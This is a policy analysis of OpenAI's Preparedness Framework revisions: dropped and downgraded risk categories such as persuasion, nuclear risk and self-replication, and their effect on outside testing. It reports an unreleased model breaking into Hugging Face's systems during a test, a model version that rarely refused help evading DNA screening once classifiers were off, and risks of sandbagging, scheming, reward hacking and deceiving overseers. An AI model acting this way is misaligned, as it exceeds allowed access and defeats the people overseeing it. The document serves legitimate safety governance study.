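# Dropped and Downgraded Risk Categories in AI Developers' Safety Frameworks, and What Happens to Outside Testing

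## How safety frameworks list risks, and who tests for them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the severe risks it will measure in its most capable models and states what it will do when a model reaches a given limit. Typical risks include help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks. Developers write these policies themselves, and when they revise them they may drop a risk, demote it to a class with looser requirements, split it or promote it. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped persuasion from its list and moved nuclear risk and parts of model autonomy (a model's capacity to act without human direction) to a class for further research. These changes matter because many of a developer's promises about testing and disclosure cover only the risks on the list.

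METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company published one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more have joined since. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so at least eight of the twenty that promised one had none by December 2025. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Fewer cover persuasion, models that copy themselves across servers, or models that deceive their developers.

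### From a listed risk to a published result

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, has had three "Tracked Categories" of risk since April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The biological category is convenient to follow from start to finish because outsiders have written about it in some detail.

A developer starts with a threat model, which is a plausible route from something a model can do to a catastrophe. For example, a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen could get the know-how they lack from a model. The developer then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a described level of ability that requires the developer to act once a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces OpenAI's current text, which has two thresholds for biology. A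 model is High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can run the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat on connected equipment without a human.

Evaluations then estimate where a given model stands. They have to draw out the most the model can do, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will score low even if it knows the answers. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and it treats the result as a lower bound because better tools and prompts may extract more later. Some tests are question sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks hard practical questions about virology. Human experts score 21.6% on it. SecureBio, an independent evaluator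 of biological risk, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026, scored about 61% on the questions it answered. Other tests more closely resemble the threat model. For two launches in 2025, OpenAI had a panel of specialists test their own biological scenarios on a version that answers any request, and score how much it would help a novice compared with someone like themselves.

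OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a person could achieve with the model. These scores measure that only indirectly, so someone has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records that in July 2025 the company "decided to treat" the launch of a new agent as High in biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards for that level. In biology, these include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using separate filters, known as classifiers, to block dangerous exchanges.

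A risk rating can also affect a model's development before release. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools and kept a significant number of research workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. A security incident a few weeks earlier had also pushed the company toward such measures, so the rating was probably not the only cause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, that September.

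As the last step, the developer publishes its safety tests and results, usually in a system card released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a chapter for each Tracked Category, and further chapters on threat models and safeguards. The biology and chemistry chapter separates evaluations for the High threshold from those for the Critical threshold. Listed risks get long coverage, with the biological material filling pages 7 to 22 (page numbers from Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). This material includes exploratory work as well as the tests that decide the rating. In one exercise, the model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments that OpenAI had collected from seven academics. In another, an outside firm, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone.

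### OpenAI's framework of December 2023

The first version of this system was simpler and in some respects broader. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four categories of catastrophic risk, which the company defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people.

| Category | What it covered | Ability that counted as High |
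|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets with no human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats | Help in creating such weapons | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or lets anyone with basic training in a relevant field create one |
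| Persuasion | Convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them | Persuades as effectively as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | Acting over many steps and adapting when circumstances change | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards improving itself |

Each category had four levels of increasing concern: low, medium, high and critical. Low meant that the risk was not yet a significant problem. For CBRN threats, a model rated low was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A model rated medium gave existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat, and one rated critical could help anyone create such a threat. OpenAI called its estimates of these levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

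Two of OpenAI's risk categories covered more than their names suggest. OpenAI put its tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion, and its tests for self-replication and AI research under model autonomy. Removing or splitting either category would therefore affect several kinds of test.

The ratings went into a scorecard with two columns. One gave the risk before mitigation, which OpenAI meant to measure on the worst version of a model it could devise, including copies fine-tuned for a particular misuse. The other gave the risk with safeguards in place. OpenAI undertook to repeat the tests before, during and after training, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Three rules followed from the scores:

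- If a model scored high or above before mitigation in any category, OpenAI had to harden its security against theft of the model.
- OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below after mitigation.
- It could go on developing only models that scored high or below after mitigation.

A score in one category was enough to trigger a rule. A model that was harmless in biology but scored high in persuasion would have had to wait for mitigations. The first of OpenAI's two worked examples was a high persuasion score.

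The document also contained a sample scorecard, with invented ratings and an X where each percentage would go. It listed three possible tests for CBRN threats, four for cybersecurity, five for autonomy and nine for persuasion. The persuasion tests ranged from whether political articles written by the model changed readers' views to whether the model could get OpenAI's own employees to run code with a hidden backdoor. OpenAI offered the tests as illustrations and did not commit to running any particular one, but they show that in 2023 it thought it could measure persuasion.

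OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the tests, kept the scorecard and proposed changes to the list of risk categories, with the evidence for and against each change. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed each proposal. OpenAI's leadership then decided, and the board could reverse the decision. No outsider had a part in this process. OpenAI called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and mostly expected to add to it, and the scorecard had a row for "unknown unknowns". But the procedure covered any amendment, so the company could also use it to remove a category.

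OpenAI kept parts of the 2023 design under other names. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the scorecard became a set of Capabilities Reports. The company also promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. In August 2026 it said it would revise the framework again.

### Outside testers and what they need

External testing means evaluation by people who do not work for the developer. Some work for government bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both of which work with OpenAI. Others work for non-profits and other independent evaluators, most of which specialise. METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, Apollo Research looks for scheming (a model pursuing aims that it hides from its developers), SecureBio covers biology, and Irregular covers cyberattacks.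 A third group is individual contractors, who include subject-matter experts who judge how useful a model's answers would be in practice and red-teamers who try to break its safeguards.

Outside testers all depend on the developer, and their most basic need is time with the model before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. Testers of dangerous capabilities also need a version with fewer refusals, for the same reason the developer's own staff do. Evaluators who look for scheming need to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because a model that underperforms on purpose may reveal this only there.

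Sometimes outsiders cannot realistically run a test themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. The assessors needed the data and several weeks to do this, and their comments changed the final procedure. Such a review can find faults in a developer's reasoning, but it relies on experiments that the developer ran.

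SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra found a weakness that a tester with access only to the public product would have missed. The group received the model on 26 October 2026, 22 days before the public release, and reported preliminary findings four days later. In one test, SecureBio asks a model to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Every version with the full production safeguards refused every time. But a version with the biological classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models in the same condition had refused all of them. The model's own training no longer provided a second layer of protection, and the classifiers had masked this. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

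Testers also need permission to publish. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require them to submit any publication for written approval. The confidential material includes anything they learn from an unreleased model. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, have published reports after this review. OpenAI also offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment does not depend on the results. Still, because of the approval clause, when no outside report on a risk appears, readers cannot tell whether nobody tested for it or someone did and could not publish.

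### What a risk can lose when it leaves the list

The developer may stop testing for the risk internally. Its staff would then have no current estimate of what a new model can do in that area. The risk would also have no working threshold, so nothing in the framework would require a safeguard or hold back a release because of it.

A developer can also keep testing for a risk but stop publishing the results. People outside the company, including customers, legislators and independent researchers, then cannot see the results or compare one model with the next. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to publish "capability evaluations for each Tracked Category". Results for a risk outside those categories may still appear in a system card, but that clause does not require it.

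Outside testing can lapse even while the developer keeps measuring the risk and publishing its scores. The lapse removes the check on the developer's methods and the chance of a finding like SecureBio's. Academics and others can still study the released product, but only after the public has it and with the refusals and filters switched on.

One of these losses can happen without the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research in its alignment chapter, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework chapter, so outsiders do sometimes test for things that have no Tracked Category. The evidence for each loss also differs. If a system card omits a risk, that shows only that the developer no longer publishes the result. The developer may still be running the test privately, and readers usually have to rely on its word about whether it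 is. Outside tests are sometimes also documented in the evaluators' own reports, if the evaluators had permission to publish.

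## What OpenAI changed in April 2025

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, the first revision since December 2023. Two months earlier, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) had announced a revision that would refine its "risk thresholds, mitigation strategies, and more". That update still named persuasion and autonomy among the risks OpenAI evaluated. The April version removed persuasion altogether and created a second, looser class called Research Categories, for risks that OpenAI studies further but does not have to measure at every covered release.

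| Risk | December 2023 | Since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, within CBRN threats | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, within CBRN threats | Research |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, within model autonomy | Tracked, as a category of its own |
| Long-range autonomy | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research |
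| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research |
| Sandbagging | No entry | Research |
| Undermining safeguards | No entry, though deception tests came under persuasion | Research |
| "Unknown unknowns" | A row in the scorecard | No entry |

The revision was partly an expansion, from four named categories to eight. The additions included sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a safety test, and undermining safeguards, which includes deceiving overseers or planting flaws in the code meant to restrain a model. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* led with the additions and listed self-replication among them, but the 2023 framework already covered it. Under that framework, a model that could survive and copy itself "in the wild" with minimal human instruction would have scored Critical for autonomy, and OpenAI had committed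 not to develop such a model further until mitigations brought the score down. The 2025 version has no threshold for that ability, so self-replication was downgraded.

Parts of the old persuasion category remain under other names. The definition of long-range autonomy now includes social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) as something a model might do during an attack that no human is directing. The entry on undermining safeguards includes deception. Both entries concern a model that acts without direction or against its overseers, so neither covers a person who uses a model to sway voters.

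### The five criteria

Before it lists a risk in either class, OpenAI asks whether the capability presents a real risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 definition of catastrophic risk had the same dollar figure but referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands of people. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

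A Tracked Category must then meet five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** It can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm as defined above.
4. **Net new.** Existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in those hands.
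5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it after the event.

A capability that fails one of these criteria can still become a Research Category if it could cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI may therefore keep researching a risk it cannot yet measure, but it excludes from both classes any risk it considers incapable of severe harm.

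OpenAI did not publish a criterion-by-criterion assessment of any category, but its descriptions of biological and nuclear weapons contain enough detail to reconstruct one for each. The comparison is fair because both risks belonged to the same category until April 2025.

Biology meets all five criteria. A novice with some technical background could use a model's advice on laboratory work to produce a usable pathogen. OpenAI can measure progress towards this with tests that cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. The potential harm is severe, since a new agent that spreads easily and kills a large share of its victims could cause millions of deaths. The High threshold itself counts only the help that a model adds to the tools available in 2021. An epidemic is also hard to undo, and OpenAI expects "few available societal safeguards" against one.

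OpenAI kept chemical weapons in the same category as biological weapons but rates them as potentially less severe. It prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category, so even a listed risk may have few tests of its own.

Nuclear weapons easily meet the severity criterion, and a detonation does its harm at once. They probably meet the novelty criterion too. The expertise needed to make a working weapon is largely classified, so a model could provide help that public sources do not. Plausibility is less certain, because a would-be builder still needs fissile material and specialised equipment. Nuclear weapons most clearly fail the measurement criterion, because OpenAI says their development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context", and without the classified answers a company can hardly write a test that tracks the danger closely. OpenAI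 said it would keep building safeguards against requests for help with weapons, test whether its models refuse such requests, and consult US national security officials about how to assess the risk.

### OpenAI's reasons for splitting autonomy and removing persuasion

OpenAI split model autonomy because it saw several distinct risks within it. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category, calling it plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It warned that AI research could accelerate in ways people would find hard to follow, with consequences they could not predict. Self-improvement was also tested separately from the other parts of autonomy. OpenAI said its threat models for long-range autonomy and replication were not yet mature enough for a Tracked Category, though both "could qualify in the future". Replication has the most explicit route back to tracked status, because OpenAI's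 listed response is to convert it to a Tracked Category.

For every Research Category, OpenAI commits to developing the threat model, working on better measurement and sharing summaries of its findings "where feasible". Unlike replication or nuclear weapons, sandbagging may cause no direct harm, but a model that hides its abilities could make a biological or cyber evaluation worthless. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities.

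OpenAI first justified removing persuasion by pointing to its other policies. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, rules out using them to manipulate political views. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, also cites restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it contributes to these, for example, by sitting on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops standards for showing where digital content came from, and by supporting bills on the subject in Florida and California.

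Finally, OpenAI wrote that the framework covers risks that meet the definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not go through the five criteria, but it tied this statement to the definition, so severity was evidently the deciding criterion. That would also explain why persuasion did not become a Research Category. OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios that the framework's purpose was to focus on catastrophic risks and that it was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

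OpenAI took a different view in 2023, when it wrote that a model with a High persuasion score could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes", and that one with a Critical score would be a weapon for controlling nation-states. The April 2025 framework defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a manipulated election qualifies only if it leads to such harm on the required scale.

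### Changes to levels and thresholds

OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that the 2023 version had allowed OpenAI to release only models rated medium risk or lower. OpenAI may now release a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To judge this, it assesses each safeguard separately and collects the findings in a Safeguards Report. It previously repeated the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed.

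According to Axios, OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium on persuasion. The new scheme has no medium level, so even if OpenAI had kept the category, that result would have had no label and would not have required OpenAI to do anything.

Another addition lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

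An appendix to the framework lists twelve changes, including the removal of persuasion and the demotion of nuclear risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, warns readers not to rely on this list because it is incomplete. A comparison of the 2023 and 2025 versions confirms that it omits at least three changes. In 2023, a model counted as Critical if it could help anyone at all to create a known biological threat, and the 2025 threshold leaves out that case. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity became easier to reach, because it now requires working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" rather than "across all software projects". A conditional clause on third-party evaluation also replaced a promise of independent audits.

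Fortune reported that several safety and security experts commended OpenAI for publishing the new version voluntarily and for its clearer categories. Others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were concerned.

### Who can approve such a change

The procedure is largely unchanged from 2023. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions.

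The second version gives less detail about how to propose a change. OpenAI dropped the instruction to submit evidence for and against a change and does not say who may propose one. Leadership still appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, but the text no longer mentions consulting the board about appointments.

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

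### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In 2025, OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and expected to update it again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It had then specified safeguards only for High capability. If a model reached Critical, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked out what a Critical standard required.

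On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra. Weeks earlier, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from scored attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and that it would revise the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

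Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The December 2023 date understates the changes OpenAI made in April 2025, when it replaced the list of risks, the levels and several of the thresholds.

The August announcement was about unauthorised access, deception and attempts to defeat safeguards by models during training. This overlaps with one Research Category, undermining safeguards, but OpenAI did not say whether it would promote that category. The announcement did not mention persuasion, nuclear weapons or self-replication.

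The first Critical model arrived before the update. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release. The same post described those safeguards, and its link for "Preparedness Framework" still led to OpenAI's April 2025 page. The finding also relied on the 2025 wording. OpenAI described Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which is less than the "all software projects" in the 2023 wording.

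In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that any frontier reinforcement learning run should continue only if supported by a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, and said the company was working on a framework to codify this practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organized the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. Neither document is a new version of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

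OpenAI now addresses persuasion in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company published it in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations. In the Preparedness Framework itself, OpenAI has apparently not reversed its April 2025 decisions to move or remove risks.

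## How a risk's listing decides whether outsiders test it

OpenAI's promises about outside scrutiny are in section 5.2 of the 2025 Preparedness Framework. Its four clauses cover the publication of results, third-party evaluation of models, third-party testing of safeguards, and expert opinions. The first two refer to Tracked Categories, so they no longer apply to a risk that OpenAI removes or demotes. Even for risks that are still tracked, OpenAI decides at several points whether to involve outsiders.

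### The clauses of 2025

The evaluation clause has the heading "Third-party evaluation of tracked model capabilities", and a good deal has to happen before it takes effect.

The release must first fall under the framework. OpenAI applies it to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and some agents that only its own staff use. But only Tracked Categories have thresholds. If OpenAI gave an existing model a long memory of each user, and this made the model much more persuasive, the change would not bring the release under the framework unless it also affected the model's capabilities in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement.

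OpenAI then runs automated tests that it calls scalable evaluations. It sets "indicative thresholds" for these tests in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence through a "deep dive". A deep dive may include an independent evaluation or a study in a biology laboratory, but it does not guarantee either, because it may consist only of consultations with experts.

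If OpenAI deems that a release warrants deeper testing of a Tracked Category, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". OpenAI makes both judgements, and the text sets no standard for either. If the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the advisory group may recommend no further action. This saves scarce testers' time, but it can exclude them when they would be most useful, after OpenAI's own tests have missed an ability. The tests could miss one if the model sandbags.

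The publication clause has fewer conditions. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to release the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations for each Tracked Category and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is above a High threshold, OpenAI adds information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. The final item covers "any other context" about the model that was decisive in the decision to deploy. A persuasion result could still come under that item, but it is unlikely to have been decisive because persuasion has no threshold.

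The other two clauses do not mention Tracked Categories, so neither excludes persuasion. Under the first, OpenAI will have third parties stress-test its safeguards if it deems this warranted and high-quality testing is available, and it may seek such tests particularly for models above a High threshold. Under the second, the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get independent expert opinion on the evidence it receives. But the group's work under the framework is mostly to judge Tracked Category capabilities and the safeguards for them, so it would seldom have persuasion evidence to send to an expert.

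| | Tracked Category | Research Category | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on every covered model | Yes | No promise | No promise, though OpenAI says it still studies persuasive capabilities |
| Published results | Evaluations for each category, subject to redaction | Summaries "where feasible" | No promise |
| Independent evaluation of a model | If OpenAI deems deeper testing warranted, and when available and feasible | No promise | No promise |
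| Other work with outside experts | Possible opinions on the evidence | Joint work on threat models and measurement | No promise |

For Research Categories, OpenAI promises to involve outsiders only in developing the methods. An expert who helps design a self-replication test has no guarantee of running it on the next model or seeing the score.

### What the 2023 text promised

The 2023 framework had a broader audit clause. OpenAI wrote that its scorecard evaluations and the corresponding mitigations "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties". The auditors would check that OpenAI had reported its results accurately, by either reproducing the findings or reviewing the methods. The scorecard had a row for each of the four categories, so the clause covered persuasion, nuclear weapons and every part of model autonomy.

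In a separate clause, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" to deepen red-teaming and capability testing. The clause named no risk category and did not depend on the result of an internal test.

In OpenAI's worked example of a High persuasion score, an outside audit confirmed before release that mitigations had brought the risk down to medium. The example assumes that "qualified and effective auditors can be found".

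Even under the 2023 promise, the company could have held few audits without breaking its word. The Safety Advisory Group set how often audits took place, with no required minimum. Leadership made the final decision on each accountability measure, though the board could reverse it.

Still, OpenAI promises less under the new wording. In 2023 audits were the default and only their timing was left open, but now OpenAI must first decide that a release warrants deeper testing. The evaluation clause covers three categories, while the audit covered every category on the scorecard. The duty to check OpenAI's reported results is also gone. An outside evaluator who runs a separate test may expose a mistake in those results, but an auditor would have looked for one. Nothing directly replaces the general promise of access for researchers and governments.

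OpenAI's 2025 framework makes a stronger commitment to publication than the 2023 version for the three Tracked Categories. The 2023 framework required that reports and decisions be visible to the board and within OpenAI, with redactions. It mentioned system cards as an existing practice but did not promise to publish the scorecard. The 2025 revision that added the disclosure clause also removed persuasion from the list.

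For *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) studied the wording of the whole framework. They used affordance analysis, which sorts what a text demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows. They combined this with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue, to see which risks the framework covers. They found that it requests evaluation of only a small minority of these risks, and that it allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities. The second finding is easy to confirm, because OpenAI gives its leadership all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks".

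The framework covers little of a general risk catalogue partly because OpenAI meant it to address only the most severe risks. An analysis of wording also cannot show what a company does in practice, and OpenAI often arranges more outside testing than the framework requires.

### Who tested o3

On 16 April 2025, the day after it published the revision, OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, later asked which independent organisations had tested o3 for dangerous capabilities before release, OpenAI named five.

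| Outside body | What it tested in o3 | Standing of the risk at release |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | Cyber and biological capabilities | Tracked |
| UK AISI | Cyber, chemical and biological capabilities; autonomy; an early version of the safeguards | Tracked, apart from the parts of autonomy in Research Categories |
| METR | General autonomous capabilities; reward hacking (gaming the score of a task without doing what its author wanted) | Mainly Research for autonomy; no entry for reward hacking |
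| Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | Evasion, simulated network attacks and the exploitation of software flaws | Tracked |
| Apollo Research | Scheming and strategic deception | Research, under undermining safeguards |

The access terms were fairly generous for the field. Some evaluators had a version without refusal training or filters. The longest continuous access lasted more than two weeks, and query limits were higher than the public's. But findings from before release needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into its system card. Evaluators could publish freely on tests they ran independently on the released model.

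OpenAI mentioned no outside test of persuasive power or of nuclear and radiological risk, although both had been on the list until the day before. Given the length of access, at least one evaluator must have started while the 2023 framework was still in force. Being listed was evidently not enough to bring in an independent organisation for either risk. Alternatively, OpenAI may have planned the testing with the new list in mind. The survey answer is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

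Two details complicate this. OpenAI's 2023 framework included deception tests in its persuasion category, so Apollo Research covered part of that category, though not changing voters' minds. The institute also asked only about organisations, and about the dangers a company had prioritised (in its safety framework, if it had one), so an individual contractor could have tested persuasion without appearing in the answer.

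Outsiders keep testing for scheming even though it has only research status. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 that covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. In a general description of its outside evaluations in 2025, OpenAI gave biosecurity, cybersecurity, self-improvement and scheming as examples. All of these except scheming correspond to Tracked Categories.

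Tracked status does not reliably lead to outside testing, and outsiders can test a risk that lacks it. Listing a risk as tracked gives outsiders a commitment they can cite when OpenAI leaves a test out. Without that commitment, they depend on OpenAI's interest in the subject, or on arrangements outside the framework, such as the voluntary agreements with government institutes that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes.

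### A possible feedback loop

Two of the five criteria for a Tracked Category are that OpenAI can measure the capability and that it has a plausible threat model ending in severe harm. Once OpenAI tracks a risk, it must maintain the threat model, develop or adopt tests, and run them on each covered model. This work produces much of the evidence a risk needs to qualify, so a risk that leaves the list could stay off because nobody is producing that evidence. This is an inference from the criteria and duties, and OpenAI does not describe the effect itself.

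If OpenAI stops testing a capability at each release, there are no new scores to compare with earlier ones. Outside evaluators can no longer cite a clause in the framework when they ask for early access or for a version without refusals, so they study the public product, which OpenAI is often about to replace. When OpenAI next reviews its list of risks, it has little evidence of what its newest models can do in that area.

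The loop should be weakest for Research Categories. Besides its work on measurement, OpenAI promises to review the findings periodically, and the Safety Advisory Group uses these reviews to consider whether to recommend changing the framework. This addresses the problem directly, but OpenAI sets no deadline or required amount of work.

Persuasion has no such commitment, but better measurement alone would not restore it as a risk category. OpenAI apparently doubted that the harm would be severe enough, so even an experiment in which a model changed many people's votes would not suffice without a threat model showing how those changed votes could lead to severe harm. An outsider could write one now, because it requires argument and knowledge of politics more than access to an unreleased model. The harm need not have happened already, since OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards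 against harms nobody has yet seen.

Outside advice, new laws or evidence of misuse could break this loop. OpenAI says it chooses what to track by drawing, where appropriate, on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government, as well as on "relevant legal and policy mandates". A legislature could therefore give OpenAI a reason to measure a risk it had stopped tracking, and European rules already have their own provisions on outside evaluation. Evidence of misuse could also provide a reason, and in 2023 OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for watching for it. OpenAI still promises to review the Tracked Categories periodically but no longer assigns that job to a particular team.

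Auditors could also question the list itself if their remit covered a developer's safety practices as well as its models, because choosing which risks to measure is one of those practices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous third-party assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

The loop can be escaped, as the attention to loss of control in 2026 shows. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that there were no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She added that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Under OpenAI's criteria, the lack of settled methods would be a reason to keep such a risk in a looser class. Loss of control was still the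 main subject of the outside assessments that OpenAI arranged that autumn, after its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### Who set the questions in 2026

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. The document, by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, named four areas to assess and seven principles for the work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one area was the safety case, a structured argument about risk. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case. It also wants them to examine whether its training methods reward deception, reward hacking or circumventing restrictions.

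Another area was a model's safeguards. Assessors with partial knowledge of how the system works would test whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI also wants to know whether the safeguards stop a model from giving users new capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. Those are two of the three Tracked Categories, so the 2025 list still affects what outsiders examine.

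In a safety case, by contrast, an assessor starts from a specific claim about a model and tests the evidence for it. OpenAI says a claim should state the risks it covers, its assumptions and its limits. This allows outsiders to examine risks that have no Tracked Category, but the company writes the claims. If it makes no claim about persuasion, an assessor who keeps to the safety case has nothing to check on that subject.

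Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It wrote that some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release. It called for outside evaluators to start earlier and work inside the company, with access equivalent to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" on 12 September.

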